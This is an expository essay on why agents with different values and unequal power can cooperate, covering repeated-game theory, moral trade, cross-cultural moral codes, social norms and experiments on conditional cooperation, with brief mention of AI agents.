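# What lets agents with different values and unequal power cooperate, and whether AI agents meet the conditions

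## What makes cooperation hard, and when does it pay?

Cooperation is acting in a way that requires some sacrifice or risk but leaves all the parties better off if the others do the same. People cooperate when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient, pay a tax they could dodge, or ship goods before the money arrives. They often do so with people who hold different beliefs and are much richer or better armed. Philosophers have asked for centuries how this is possible. Since about 1950, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to state the question exactly.

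People often explain cooperation by one of three conditions. The first is a shared moral code, a set of rules about how to treat others that members of a group hold themselves and each other to. The second is a cooperative bias, a tendency to cooperate beyond what self-interest would justify in the case at hand. The third is power equal enough that nobody can safely ignore anybody else. All three plausibly help, but it is less clear that cooperation requires any of them, since strangers with no shared moral code trade every day and small states sign treaties with large ones.

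The question also arises when some or all of the parties are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing code or sending messages. Developers build most current agents by connecting tools to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text.

### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation is hard. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Defecting means taking the benefit of the other's cooperation without contributing one's own share. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simple payoffs. Party A's payoff comes first in each cell.

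| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1 and raises the other party's by 2.

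A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either party could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one party defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperating party could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. A situation in which each party gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

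In the familiar story, a prosecutor tempts each of two arrested accomplices to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the story to Albert Tucker, who used it to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The entry also gives an example that is more useful here. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each has 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has nothing and the other has 3. These are the payoffs in the table, so an ordinary exchange between two people with compatible tastes is a prisoner's dilemma unless something makes both sides deliver.

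Groups face the same problem. Tewolde and colleagues use a three-party version in which each party can keep one unit or put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to its contributor. If everybody contributes, each party ends with 1.5 units, and if nobody does, each ends with 1, but a lone holdout ends with 2.

### The same parties meet again

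Most dealings last more than one round. Suppose that after each round the same two parties meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. They then play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5 and five when δ is 0.8. Repetition lets each party base its conduct on what the other did in earlier rounds.

One simple way to do so is the strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect in every round after that. Suppose B follows it, and consider A's choice. If A cooperates throughout, the expected total is

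2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, A gets 3 in this round. From then on B defects in every round, so A can do no better than defect too, for 1 a round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so **δ ≥ 1/2**. Waiting to defect in a later round does not change the comparison, because the expected future payoffs are the same from every round the parties reach. When δ is 0.8, the expected payoff is 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. When δ is 0.25, the payoffs are about 2.7 and 3.3.

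The threat also has to be believable. If punishing A hurt B, A might expect B not to do it. That problem doesn't arise here, because once both expect defection in every later round, defecting is each one's best reply. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of the prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium below 1/2, but at 1/2 many others appear, including grim trigger.

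The threshold depends on the payoffs. If T is the payoff for defecting while the other party cooperates, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). When the parties' payoffs differ, each has its own threshold and δ must meet the higher one. Experimenters choose their settings with this threshold in mind. The laboratory study *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* set T at 5, R at 4 and P at 1, with 0 for cooperating while the other defects, which puts the threshold at 1/4. Some participants played with δ at 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Others played with δ at 1/8, where games averaged 1.14 rounds and grim trigger is not an equilibrium.

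Cooperation is easier to sustain when nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, the hundredth is a single-round game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom behave like this. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. In comments on the draft, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash doubted that people reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also pointed out that what is now called grim trigger is an equilibrium when the length of the game is uncertain. Later theorists found that uncertainty about the other player can have a similar effect. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other will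 return cooperation for cooperation, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is only one equilibrium of the repeated game. By the folk theorem, if the parties are likely enough to meet again, any division of payoffs they could produce can result from some equilibrium, as long as each party gets more than the others could force it down to.

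To put this in symbols, let V be the set of feasible payoffs, meaning all the average payoffs that the parties can reach by some mixture of actions. Let mᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the others can hold party i when i responds as well as it can:

mᵢ = min max uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is i's payoff, the maximum is over i's own action aᵢ and the minimum is over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. Fudenberg and Maskin call this number the party's reservation value. Now let V* be the part of V that lies above everybody's reservation value:

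V* = { v ∈ V : vᵢ > mᵢ for every i }.

For every v in V* there is some δ₀ < 1 such that, whenever δ > δ₀, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each party i averages vᵢ per round.

The proof extends the reasoning behind grim trigger. The parties follow whatever pattern of actions yields v. If one departs from it, the others hold that party down to mᵢ from then on, and when δ is close to 1 this loss outweighs any short-term gain. It is harder to ensure that the punishers want to carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this is always possible with two parties. For more than two, they add a condition on the payoffs which ensures that the group can reward those who punish without also rewarding the offender. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because mutual defection is an equilibrium that already holds everybody to the reservation value (Manea 2016, *Repeated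 Games*).

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the reservation value is 1, because a party can always secure that much by defecting. V* therefore includes an average of 2 each, but also much less attractive arrangements. If B cooperates in every round while A defects in two rounds out of five, A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. B still does better to accept this arrangement if both expect a refusal to bring on permanent defection, which would give B only 1. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium however high δ is, as Tewolde and colleagues stress about their own version of the result.

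The folk theorem allows for many equilibria, both good and bad, but does not predict which one custom, bargaining or accident will produce. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, treat this as a main reason why repetition does not fully solve the problem of cooperation. They add that some games, such as nuclear war, are played only once.

The calculation also assumed that each party sees what the other did. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, works through a case where they see only a noisy sign of it. Two partners each get 2 a round if both work and nothing if both shirk, and a lone shirker gets 3. After each round they see a good or bad result. The probability of a good result is p if both worked and a lower q if one shirked. Under grim trigger, a single bad result ends the partnership, so if p is 0.9, partners who always work will still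 fall out after ten rounds on average. They do better to overlook some bad results. Even so, as long as the two always act alike, the best average they can keep up is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), which is 1.75 if q is 0.5. Once δ is high enough for the scheme to work, only better information, and not a higher δ, can raise this average.

### Tit-for-tat and reputation

Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy than grim trigger. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other party's previous move. The strategy became famous through Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who invited game theorists in the early 1980s to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again against 63 entrants who had all seen the results of the first tournament. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, answering defection at once, returning to cooperation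 as soon as the other player does, and being easy to understand.

Later work has made this success look more like a product of the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in the closest repeat of Axelrod's tournament, some twenty years later, tit-for-tat came fourteenth of fifty, behind more complicated programs. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the cycle. Over a long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average payoff to the mean of the four possible payoffs, which here is 1.5 instead of 2. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. The entry credits Per Molander with a formula for the largest share a player can forgive before less forgiving players start to gain an advantage. For the payoffs used here, that share is half.

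Both strategies depend on meeting the same party again. Reputation can encourage cooperation even among people who may never meet twice. If C can find out how A treated B, then C can refuse to cooperate with A, so A has a reason to treat B well. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and people supply the information through gossip or public reviews. According to Tewolde and colleagues, indirect reciprocity requires that parties see enough of their partners' past conduct and are likely to interact again with somebody.

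It is hard to say how much agents need to know about each other's past. Suppose C learns only that A once defected. A may have cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheat, and C cannot tell which without also knowing the partner's record. If C shuns A either way, people stop punishing cheats, because doing so ruins their own reputation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that when records include this information about partners and δ is high enough, reputation can sustain the same cooperative payoffs as repeated interaction. They also note that, in practice, people seem to judge others by their actions alone, without considering their partners' records.

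Reputation can also fail suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As the researchers gradually changed the model's settings, the group that could sustain cooperation went from everybody to nobody.

### Conflicting interests and differing values

Parties can have conflicting interests or different values, and the two are easy to confuse. Their interests conflict when they want the same thing and cannot both have it, as when two heirs want the same house. Their values differ when they rank outcomes differently, as when one heir would turn the house into a church and the other into a clinic. Parties who share values can still have conflicting interests, since two heirs may want the same house because they agree about what makes a house worth having.

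Differing values can make a deal easier. Bill and Rose gain from swapping caps only because their tastes differ. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) extends this idea to moral views, defining moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one example, Victoria cares most about the suffering of farm animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and he agrees to stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about greatly, and both think the world is better for it. If both had started with Victoria's views, they would have had nothing to trade.

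Two sides with directly opposed goals can still make a deal if they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, and both think well of Oxfam, so they send the $2,000 there instead. The gifts don't have to cancel out exactly. If each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other, each values the two planned gifts together as much as $500 to their own side. They should still take the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own side.

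The dilemma remains, because Rebecca would do even better if Christopher paid Oxfam while she quietly funded the campaign. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar case with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund counts 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both give to their towns. A fund that gives to its own town while the other gives to the climate counts 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 again. Neither fund is selfish in the ordinary sense, but a social dilemma can arise between any parties that pursue different goals, even generous ones.

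Moral trades also face difficulties that trading caps does not. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, points out that Rose has no reason to wish Bill liked blue caps, since his taste for red makes the swap possible. Victoria, however, thinks Paul is wrong about animals and would rather he shared her view. People like her may find it shameful to bargain over a principle. They also have reason to doubt the other side's sincerity, because a person can gain by faking a strong conviction and then selling a promise to act against it. And if politics sorts every issue into two camps, opponents have fewer causes like Oxfam that both can support.

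Pelc tested how much these obstacles matter in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to such trades, more so over donations to political parties than over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was that the other side would not keep its word, followed by discomfort at putting principles up for exchange. The paper is an early draft, and openness in a survey is weaker evidence than a record of deals kept. Still, the results suggest that moral opponents do not automatically refuse to deal with each other.

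### Power

Power here means the ability to help, harm or do without another party, and so to change what that party gains from cooperating or defecting. It is a relation between particular parties, so a rich company that depends on a single supplier may have little power over it.

The reservation value from the folk theorem makes the idea more exact. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, neither party can force the other below 1. If A gains the means to fine B one unit a round whatever B does, B's reservation value drops to 0, and equilibria then exist in which B receives barely more than nothing. If A can instead get 1.8 a round alone or with another partner, A will refuse any arrangement worth less than that, and the lopsided bargains that remain mostly favour A. If going alone gives A 2.5, A leaves, because even full cooperation gives only 2. Ord makes a related point about moral trade, where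 each side turns down any offer worse than what would happen without a deal.

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied this kind of advantage with real money. In one version of the game, the weaker player could guarantee themselves €0.10 a round by defecting. In another, the stronger player could replace a partner, who then sat out and earned nothing, so the guarantee fell to zero. This gave the stronger player no new way to hurt anyone within a round, only the ability to do without a particular partner.

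### Helpful, necessary or replaceable

People who argue about moral codes, cooperative bias and comparable power often confuse three claims. A condition helps if cooperation is more common, or lasts longer, where the condition holds. It is necessary if cooperation does not happen without it, so one sound counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, at least for the kind of setting the example comes from. A condition can also help a great deal and yet be replaceable, because something else could have the same effect.

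The parties in the grim-trigger calculation have no moral code and no cooperative bias. Each wants only its own payoff, yet they can cooperate indefinitely. So neither condition is necessary when δ is at least 1/2, each party can see what the other does, and each expects the other to play grim trigger. That last expectation is a large assumption, because two parties who expect each other to defect will also be proved right. A moral code might help people know what conduct to expect from each other, and a cooperative bias might lead someone to cooperate first. When people meet only once or cannot see what the others did, the calculation gives no support to cooperation, and the case for needing a code or a bias is stronger.

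Courts are an example of replacement. If a court fines every defector 2 units, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector brings −1 instead of 1. Cooperating is then better in both cases, even in a single round between strangers who despise each other. But paying for the court, staffing it honestly and obeying it are social dilemmas too.

The calculation is less informative about comparable power, because it assumes both parties have the same power. Either can lower the other's payoff by one unit a round by ceasing to cooperate. If B had no way to respond, A would get 3 instead of 2 in every round by defecting, and no value of δ would give A a reason to stop. B therefore needs some power over A, but the calculation doesn't require it to equal A's power over B.

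## How much of a moral code do cooperating people share?

The expectations that grim trigger depends on may come from a shared moral code. Anthropologists have found some moral rules nearly everywhere they have looked. But people who cooperate usually agree about some rules and disagree about many others, so it matters which ones they need to share.

### Morality as a set of solutions

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is the set of instincts, customs and institutions people use to solve the recurring problems of living together. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, so their theory, morality-as-cooperation, predicts several kinds of moral rule. Reciprocity addresses the prisoner's dilemma. Group loyalty and local conventions help people who want to act together but don't know what the others will do. Rivals for food, land or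 mates can avoid a ruinous fight if the weaker one backs down, if they split the prize, or if they leave it with whoever held it first. The theory therefore counts bravery and deference as forms of cooperation, because displays of strength and submission can settle a contest before anybody is hurt.

The theory predicts that people in every culture will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The table shows how many approving passages the researchers found for each, and how many societies the passages came from.

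| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve | Approving passages | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Looking after relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Exchange that one side could exploit | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | Contests, through displays of strength | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | Contests, through displays of submission | 133 | 35 |
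| Dividing disputed resources | Bargaining over something divisible | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting others' property | Fights over what somebody already holds | 218 | 54 |

The passages come from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of reports by anthropologists and other observers. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The three resolved all their differences through discussion. Before that, their agreement was moderate overall but poor for dividing disputed resources, because the third coder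 had counted praise for any kind of sharing.

There were 962 moral judgements in 761 paragraphs, and all but one were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness. In seven other passages about the Chuuk, respect for property is judged favourably.

No society in the sample condemned any of the seven behaviours, though the researchers found an average of only 4.4 of them in each society. Sparse records probably explain part of the gap, since societies with more text in the archive also showed more of the behaviours. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals*, using a computer to count words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the seven in most societies. However, counting words is a cruder method than having people read the texts,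 and the same theory guided the choice of words.

### What praise leaves open

The study recorded whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much weight they gave it, so it supports a weaker claim than the one Curry made in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*: "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." Curry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places, while keeping the group united came first in others.

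Such differences in ranking can matter a lot. The philosopher David Wong, in a comment published with the study, points to a disagreement within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thinkers valued family and justice, but they would disagree about whether a son who stays silent has done wrong.

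People can also agree on a value and still disagree about what it requires. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then chose how to split their joint earnings. Players who had done more work thought a split in proportion to work was fairer, while those who had done less thought an equal split was fairer. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, because people who can choose among cooperative arrangements will prefer the one that pays them most. Even if they are right, a shared commitment to fairness does not settle the terms of a deal.

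Moral codes also include many rules with no obvious use in cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, mentions rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues answer that people moralise disgust only where it serves cooperation, for instance by keeping infection from spreading, and that sexual morality may turn out to be cooperation about sex. They concede that this needs testing. If the critics are even partly right, two people can disagree about large parts of their moral codes and still agree on the parts that help them cooperate.

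Researchers cannot tell from the study whether cooperation needs a moral code, because it recorded what people praised, not how often they cooperated. If every society praises these behaviours, there is also no society without that praise to compare them with. The theory makes the question even harder to test, because it counts any lasting solution to a problem of cooperation as part of morality.

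### From joint work to obligation

Approval is also weaker than obligation. Somebody can admire promise-keeping without feeling bound by a promise. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with apes, argues that the feeling of being bound comes from work that people could only do together.

Tomasello's account starts with early humans who could no longer find enough food alone. Two people hunting together had a joint goal and separate roles, such as driving the animal and spearing it. Each needed the other, so each had a reason to care how the other fared and to be known as a good partner. Each also learned what both roles demanded and saw that the same standards applied to whoever filled them. Once they had agreed to hunt, either could rebuke the other for slacking, and the rebuke was effective because the slacker had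 accepted the same standard. Tomasello calls the ability to form a "we" with a partner in this way joint intentionality. On his view, people feel obligation when they judge themselves as their partner would judge them, and not only when they fear what the partner might do.

Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended this attitude from the pair to the whole group. They came to expect any member, even one they had never met, to know the group's ways and follow them.

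Experiments with children fit the first part of the story. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds obtain uneven rewards. The child who got more evened out the shares more often when the two had worked together for the rewards than when they had worked separately or found them. Chimpanzees showed no comparable effect. This is good evidence that joint work changes how young children treat each other, but it cannot confirm the order of events in prehistory.

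If the account is right, two people can come to have obligations to each other by working on a task together, without sharing a religion or upbringing. They need to share a goal while the task lasts and have some agreement about what each role involves.

### Norms that few people endorse

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms requires even less agreement. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there, provided that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. If people lose either expectation, they may stop following the rule.

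In a queue, for example, most people will wait their turn if others are waiting, and would object to a queue-jumper. The same people may push forward in a crowd where nobody is queuing, even though their opinion of queues hasn't changed.

Bicchieri also shows how a norm changes the payoffs in a game. Suppose a person who cares about the norm loses k units of satisfaction for every unit that their breach costs the other party. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, A's defection against a cooperating B lowers B's payoff from 2 to 0. A's own payoff from defecting is then worth 3 − 2k, so cooperating is at least as good when

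2 ≥ 3 − 2k, or **k ≥ 1/2**.

If B defects, the norm no longer requires A to cooperate, so A defects and gets 1 rather than 0. When both care enough about the norm, each wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium even in a single round, and mutual defection remains one. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

This definition doesn't require anybody to think the rule is good. People see what others do and hear what they say in public, but have to guess what they think in private. If everybody dislikes a rule but believes everybody else supports it, they may all follow it, and each person's obedience then strengthens the others' mistaken belief. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

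*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, reports that most of the young married men in a study in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

A norm can thus hold among people who share few convictions, as long as they share expectations. This makes it easier to agree on common rules, but it also lets harmful rules survive. Rules that rest on a mistake about other people's opinions can collapse quickly once people learn what others actually think.

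Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, points out that norms let people rely on others they cannot identify. For example, a driver goes through a green light at full speed because other drivers almost always stop at red. He also notes that each person belongs to several overlapping societies, which may have different ethics, and has to work out which rules apply in a given situation. Even well-meaning people can misjudge this.

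### The same game with different rules

Economic experiments show how much such expectations differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive offer, and the first, expecting this, would offer almost nothing.

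Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this and similar games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, and reported the results in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). No group consistently behaved as though only money mattered. But average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the sum, while university students usually offer 43 to 48 percent. Machiguenga proposers in the Peruvian Amazon offered little, and responders almost always accepted. Some Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea turned down offers of more than half. The researchers link these refusals to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

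People tended to make higher offers in societies where they traded more and where making a living depended more on working with people outside the family. In later experiments, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues found that people who relied more on markets, or who followed a world religion such as Islam or Christianity, made more equal offers to anonymous partners. These are correlations, so trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade.

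The players were anonymous and the game was unfamiliar, so they probably fell back on the rules of whatever everyday situation it resembled. Their offers are therefore a doubtful measure of how generous they are in general. Relying on familiar rules could also cause misunderstandings. If a proposer offers a quarter, as people at home would, a responder used to equal shares might reject it and leave the proposer with nothing, though both would have acted reasonably by local standards.

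### Where the code stops

A moral code may also not cover outsiders, or may even permit people to do to them what it forbids within the group. Curry and colleagues gave their coders a list of examples that describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". The list counts siding with one's own group in a dispute, and going to war to defend it, as ways of helping the group. By these rules, a raider who robs a neighbouring people and brings the loot home could count as brave and loyal. Societies could therefore all approve of the seven behaviours and still often go to war with each other.

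In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) tested whether distance weakens moral judgement among 237 adults from five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. Participants heard seven short stories about wrongs such as theft, wife-beating and cheating a stranger in a market, and rated each act from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated each act again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

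In all seven places, people judged the acts less severely if the acts were distant in time or space. An authority's approval clearly softened judgements in four places. People still generally did not consider the distant acts acceptable. The effect was strongest in the Ukrainian village and weakest among Fijian villagers, with the Californians in the middle. Cheating a stranger in a market was among the wrongs for which distance and authority softened judgements least in the Ukrainian sample and most in California.

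This is only indirect evidence about outsiders, because Fessler and colleagues changed where the act took place, not who the victim was. Participants may also have been guessing what people in the other place would think, although the researchers consider this unlikely because the effect varied so much from story to story. Still, the results suggest that many people hold those around them to a stricter standard than they apply to people elsewhere.

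The boundary can move, however. *Cross-national willingness to share* (2025), a summary of research in 25 nations, reports that people were most likely to be generous towards Ghanaians and Kenyans and least likely to give large amounts to Americans and Chinese. People in wealthy countries were especially generous to those in poorer ones, perhaps because they wanted to reduce inequality. Dividing a researcher's money demands much less of people than keeping a treaty, but these participants did not exclude all foreigners from their moral concern.

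### Trade across religions and war within them

Historical cases are a harder test than questionnaires. In the eighteenth century, Jewish merchants in Livorno sent Mediterranean coral to Hindu merchants in Goa, who sent back Indian diamonds. Christian agents in Lisbon handled the shipments. The historian Francesca Trivellato reconstructs this trade in *The Familiarity of Strangers* (2009). The partners were thousands of miles apart, waited many months for a reply and had little hope of suing each other successfully. They relied instead on the prospect of further business, letters about who was reliable, and commercial customs they all understood.

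Agreement about religion does not prevent war either. In 1543 the Catholic Francis I of France besieged Nice alongside the Muslim Ottoman sultan's fleet, in a war against the Catholic emperor Charles V. Immanuel Kant later joked in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that Francis and Charles were in perfect harmony, since both wanted Milan. Like heirs who want the same house, the two rulers were in conflict because they valued the same thing.

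These cases show that people can cooperate without a common religion, and that a common religion is not enough to make them cooperate. It may still matter, though. Livorno's Jewish merchants hired outsiders as agents on commission, but formed full partnerships mainly with relatives. Each partner in a full partnership was liable for the other's debts, and the merchants seem to have relied on close ties where a partner's dishonesty could ruin them. The merchants also shared some morality, because all of them believed that people should pay their debts and deliver what they had promised.

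### What has to be common

The merchants needed to agree on what counted as a breach. Suppose two parties both play grim trigger but disagree about what the rule requires. In one round out of ten, on average, A does something that A considers permissible and B considers a defection. Their partnership will last ten rounds on average, even though neither meant to cheat. Noisy information can end a partnership just as quickly, but better information would not help here, because both parties saw exactly what happened. They need a common rule or a common way of deciding doubtful cases.

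This agreement may be fairly easy to reach on serious offences. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated a range of anti-social acts. They broadly agreed on which acts a society should tolerate and how much punishment the rest deserved. Local customs diverge on finer questions, such as whether late delivery breaks a contract or whether a quarter is a fair share.

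The parties also need to agree about who may respond to a breach, and how. In the records that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate, and 38 considered it a duty. If both families accept that the victim's brother may kill the murderer, the killing can stop there, but if the murderer's family considers this a second murder, it has a death of its own to avenge. Traders face a milder version of this problem. Depending on the custom, a buyer who withholds payment for a damaged shipment may be using an accepted remedy or committing a new breach, and the seller has to know which.

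Agreement about ultimate aims is less important. A Hindu and a Jewish merchant could disagree about God, food and marriage because their business did not depend on any of these. They could even have different reasons for paying their debts, as long as each expected payment and knew what would follow if it did not come. Aims matter when one side believes that the other's ordinary way of life is wrong in itself. If A thinks that B's worship harms the whole community, A sees a breach where B sees none, and a custom about damaged shipments will not settle their dispute. They need some rule of toleration that both can accept, perhaps for different reasons.

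## Are people inclined to cooperate before they know that it pays?

People who agree on what counts as a breach still need a reason to start cooperating, and a cooperative bias could provide it. To test for this bias, researchers have strangers play a social dilemma once, for real money, without learning who did what. Under these conditions, self-interest plainly favours defecting. Economists designed these experiments for people, but researchers now run them with LLMs too.

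### Anonymous games played once

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, about half of people cooperate. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a meta-analysis of 130 one-shot experiments in which the average cooperation rate was 47 percent. It also cites a study of a British game show with a similar dilemma, in which 574 contestants cooperated 53 percent of the time, though they were on television and could talk before choosing.

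*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used a public goods game to study who cooperates and when. The game works like the common pot in the first section. Each of four players has 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common project. Each token in the project returns 0.4 of its value to every player, so the player who contributed it loses 0.6 of its value.

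The players were 44 students in Zurich, who knew that they would play only once. Each first chose a contribution, and the average was 6.7 tokens, about a third of the maximum. Each also filled in a table stating what they would contribute for every average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one player in each group, whose contribution was set by their table instead of their first choice. That player was in effect moving last in a one-time game, so a purely self-interested player would have written zero in every row.

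Thirteen of the 44 did so. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more if the others did. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less. Six raised their contributions as the others' average rose to about ten tokens, then lowered them as it rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

The sample of 44 students was small, but *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found similar proportions among 140 participants. Of these, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent never gave anything.

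### Why contributions fall

Contributions in public goods games usually decline when people play repeatedly. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared 237 such games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and found that contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round.

Fischbacher and Gächter had participants both fill in the table and play ten rounds, with new groups drawn at random each round. They also paid people for correctly guessing what the others would contribute. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and the average contribution was almost always below the average guess.

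This gap is enough to produce the decline. Suppose everybody contributes 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and only 1.3 in the tenth. A group of imperfect conditional cooperators can therefore lose most of its cooperation even with no free riders. Real players adjust more slowly, because their guesses about what others will give depend partly on their earlier guesses, but Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations lead to the same result.

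### Paying to punish

Players in these games can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone else in the group. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), let players punish individuals. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings, with each token spent taking three from the target. A player who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12, but if the others spend a total of five tokens on punishment, that player loses 15 and would have done better to contribute.

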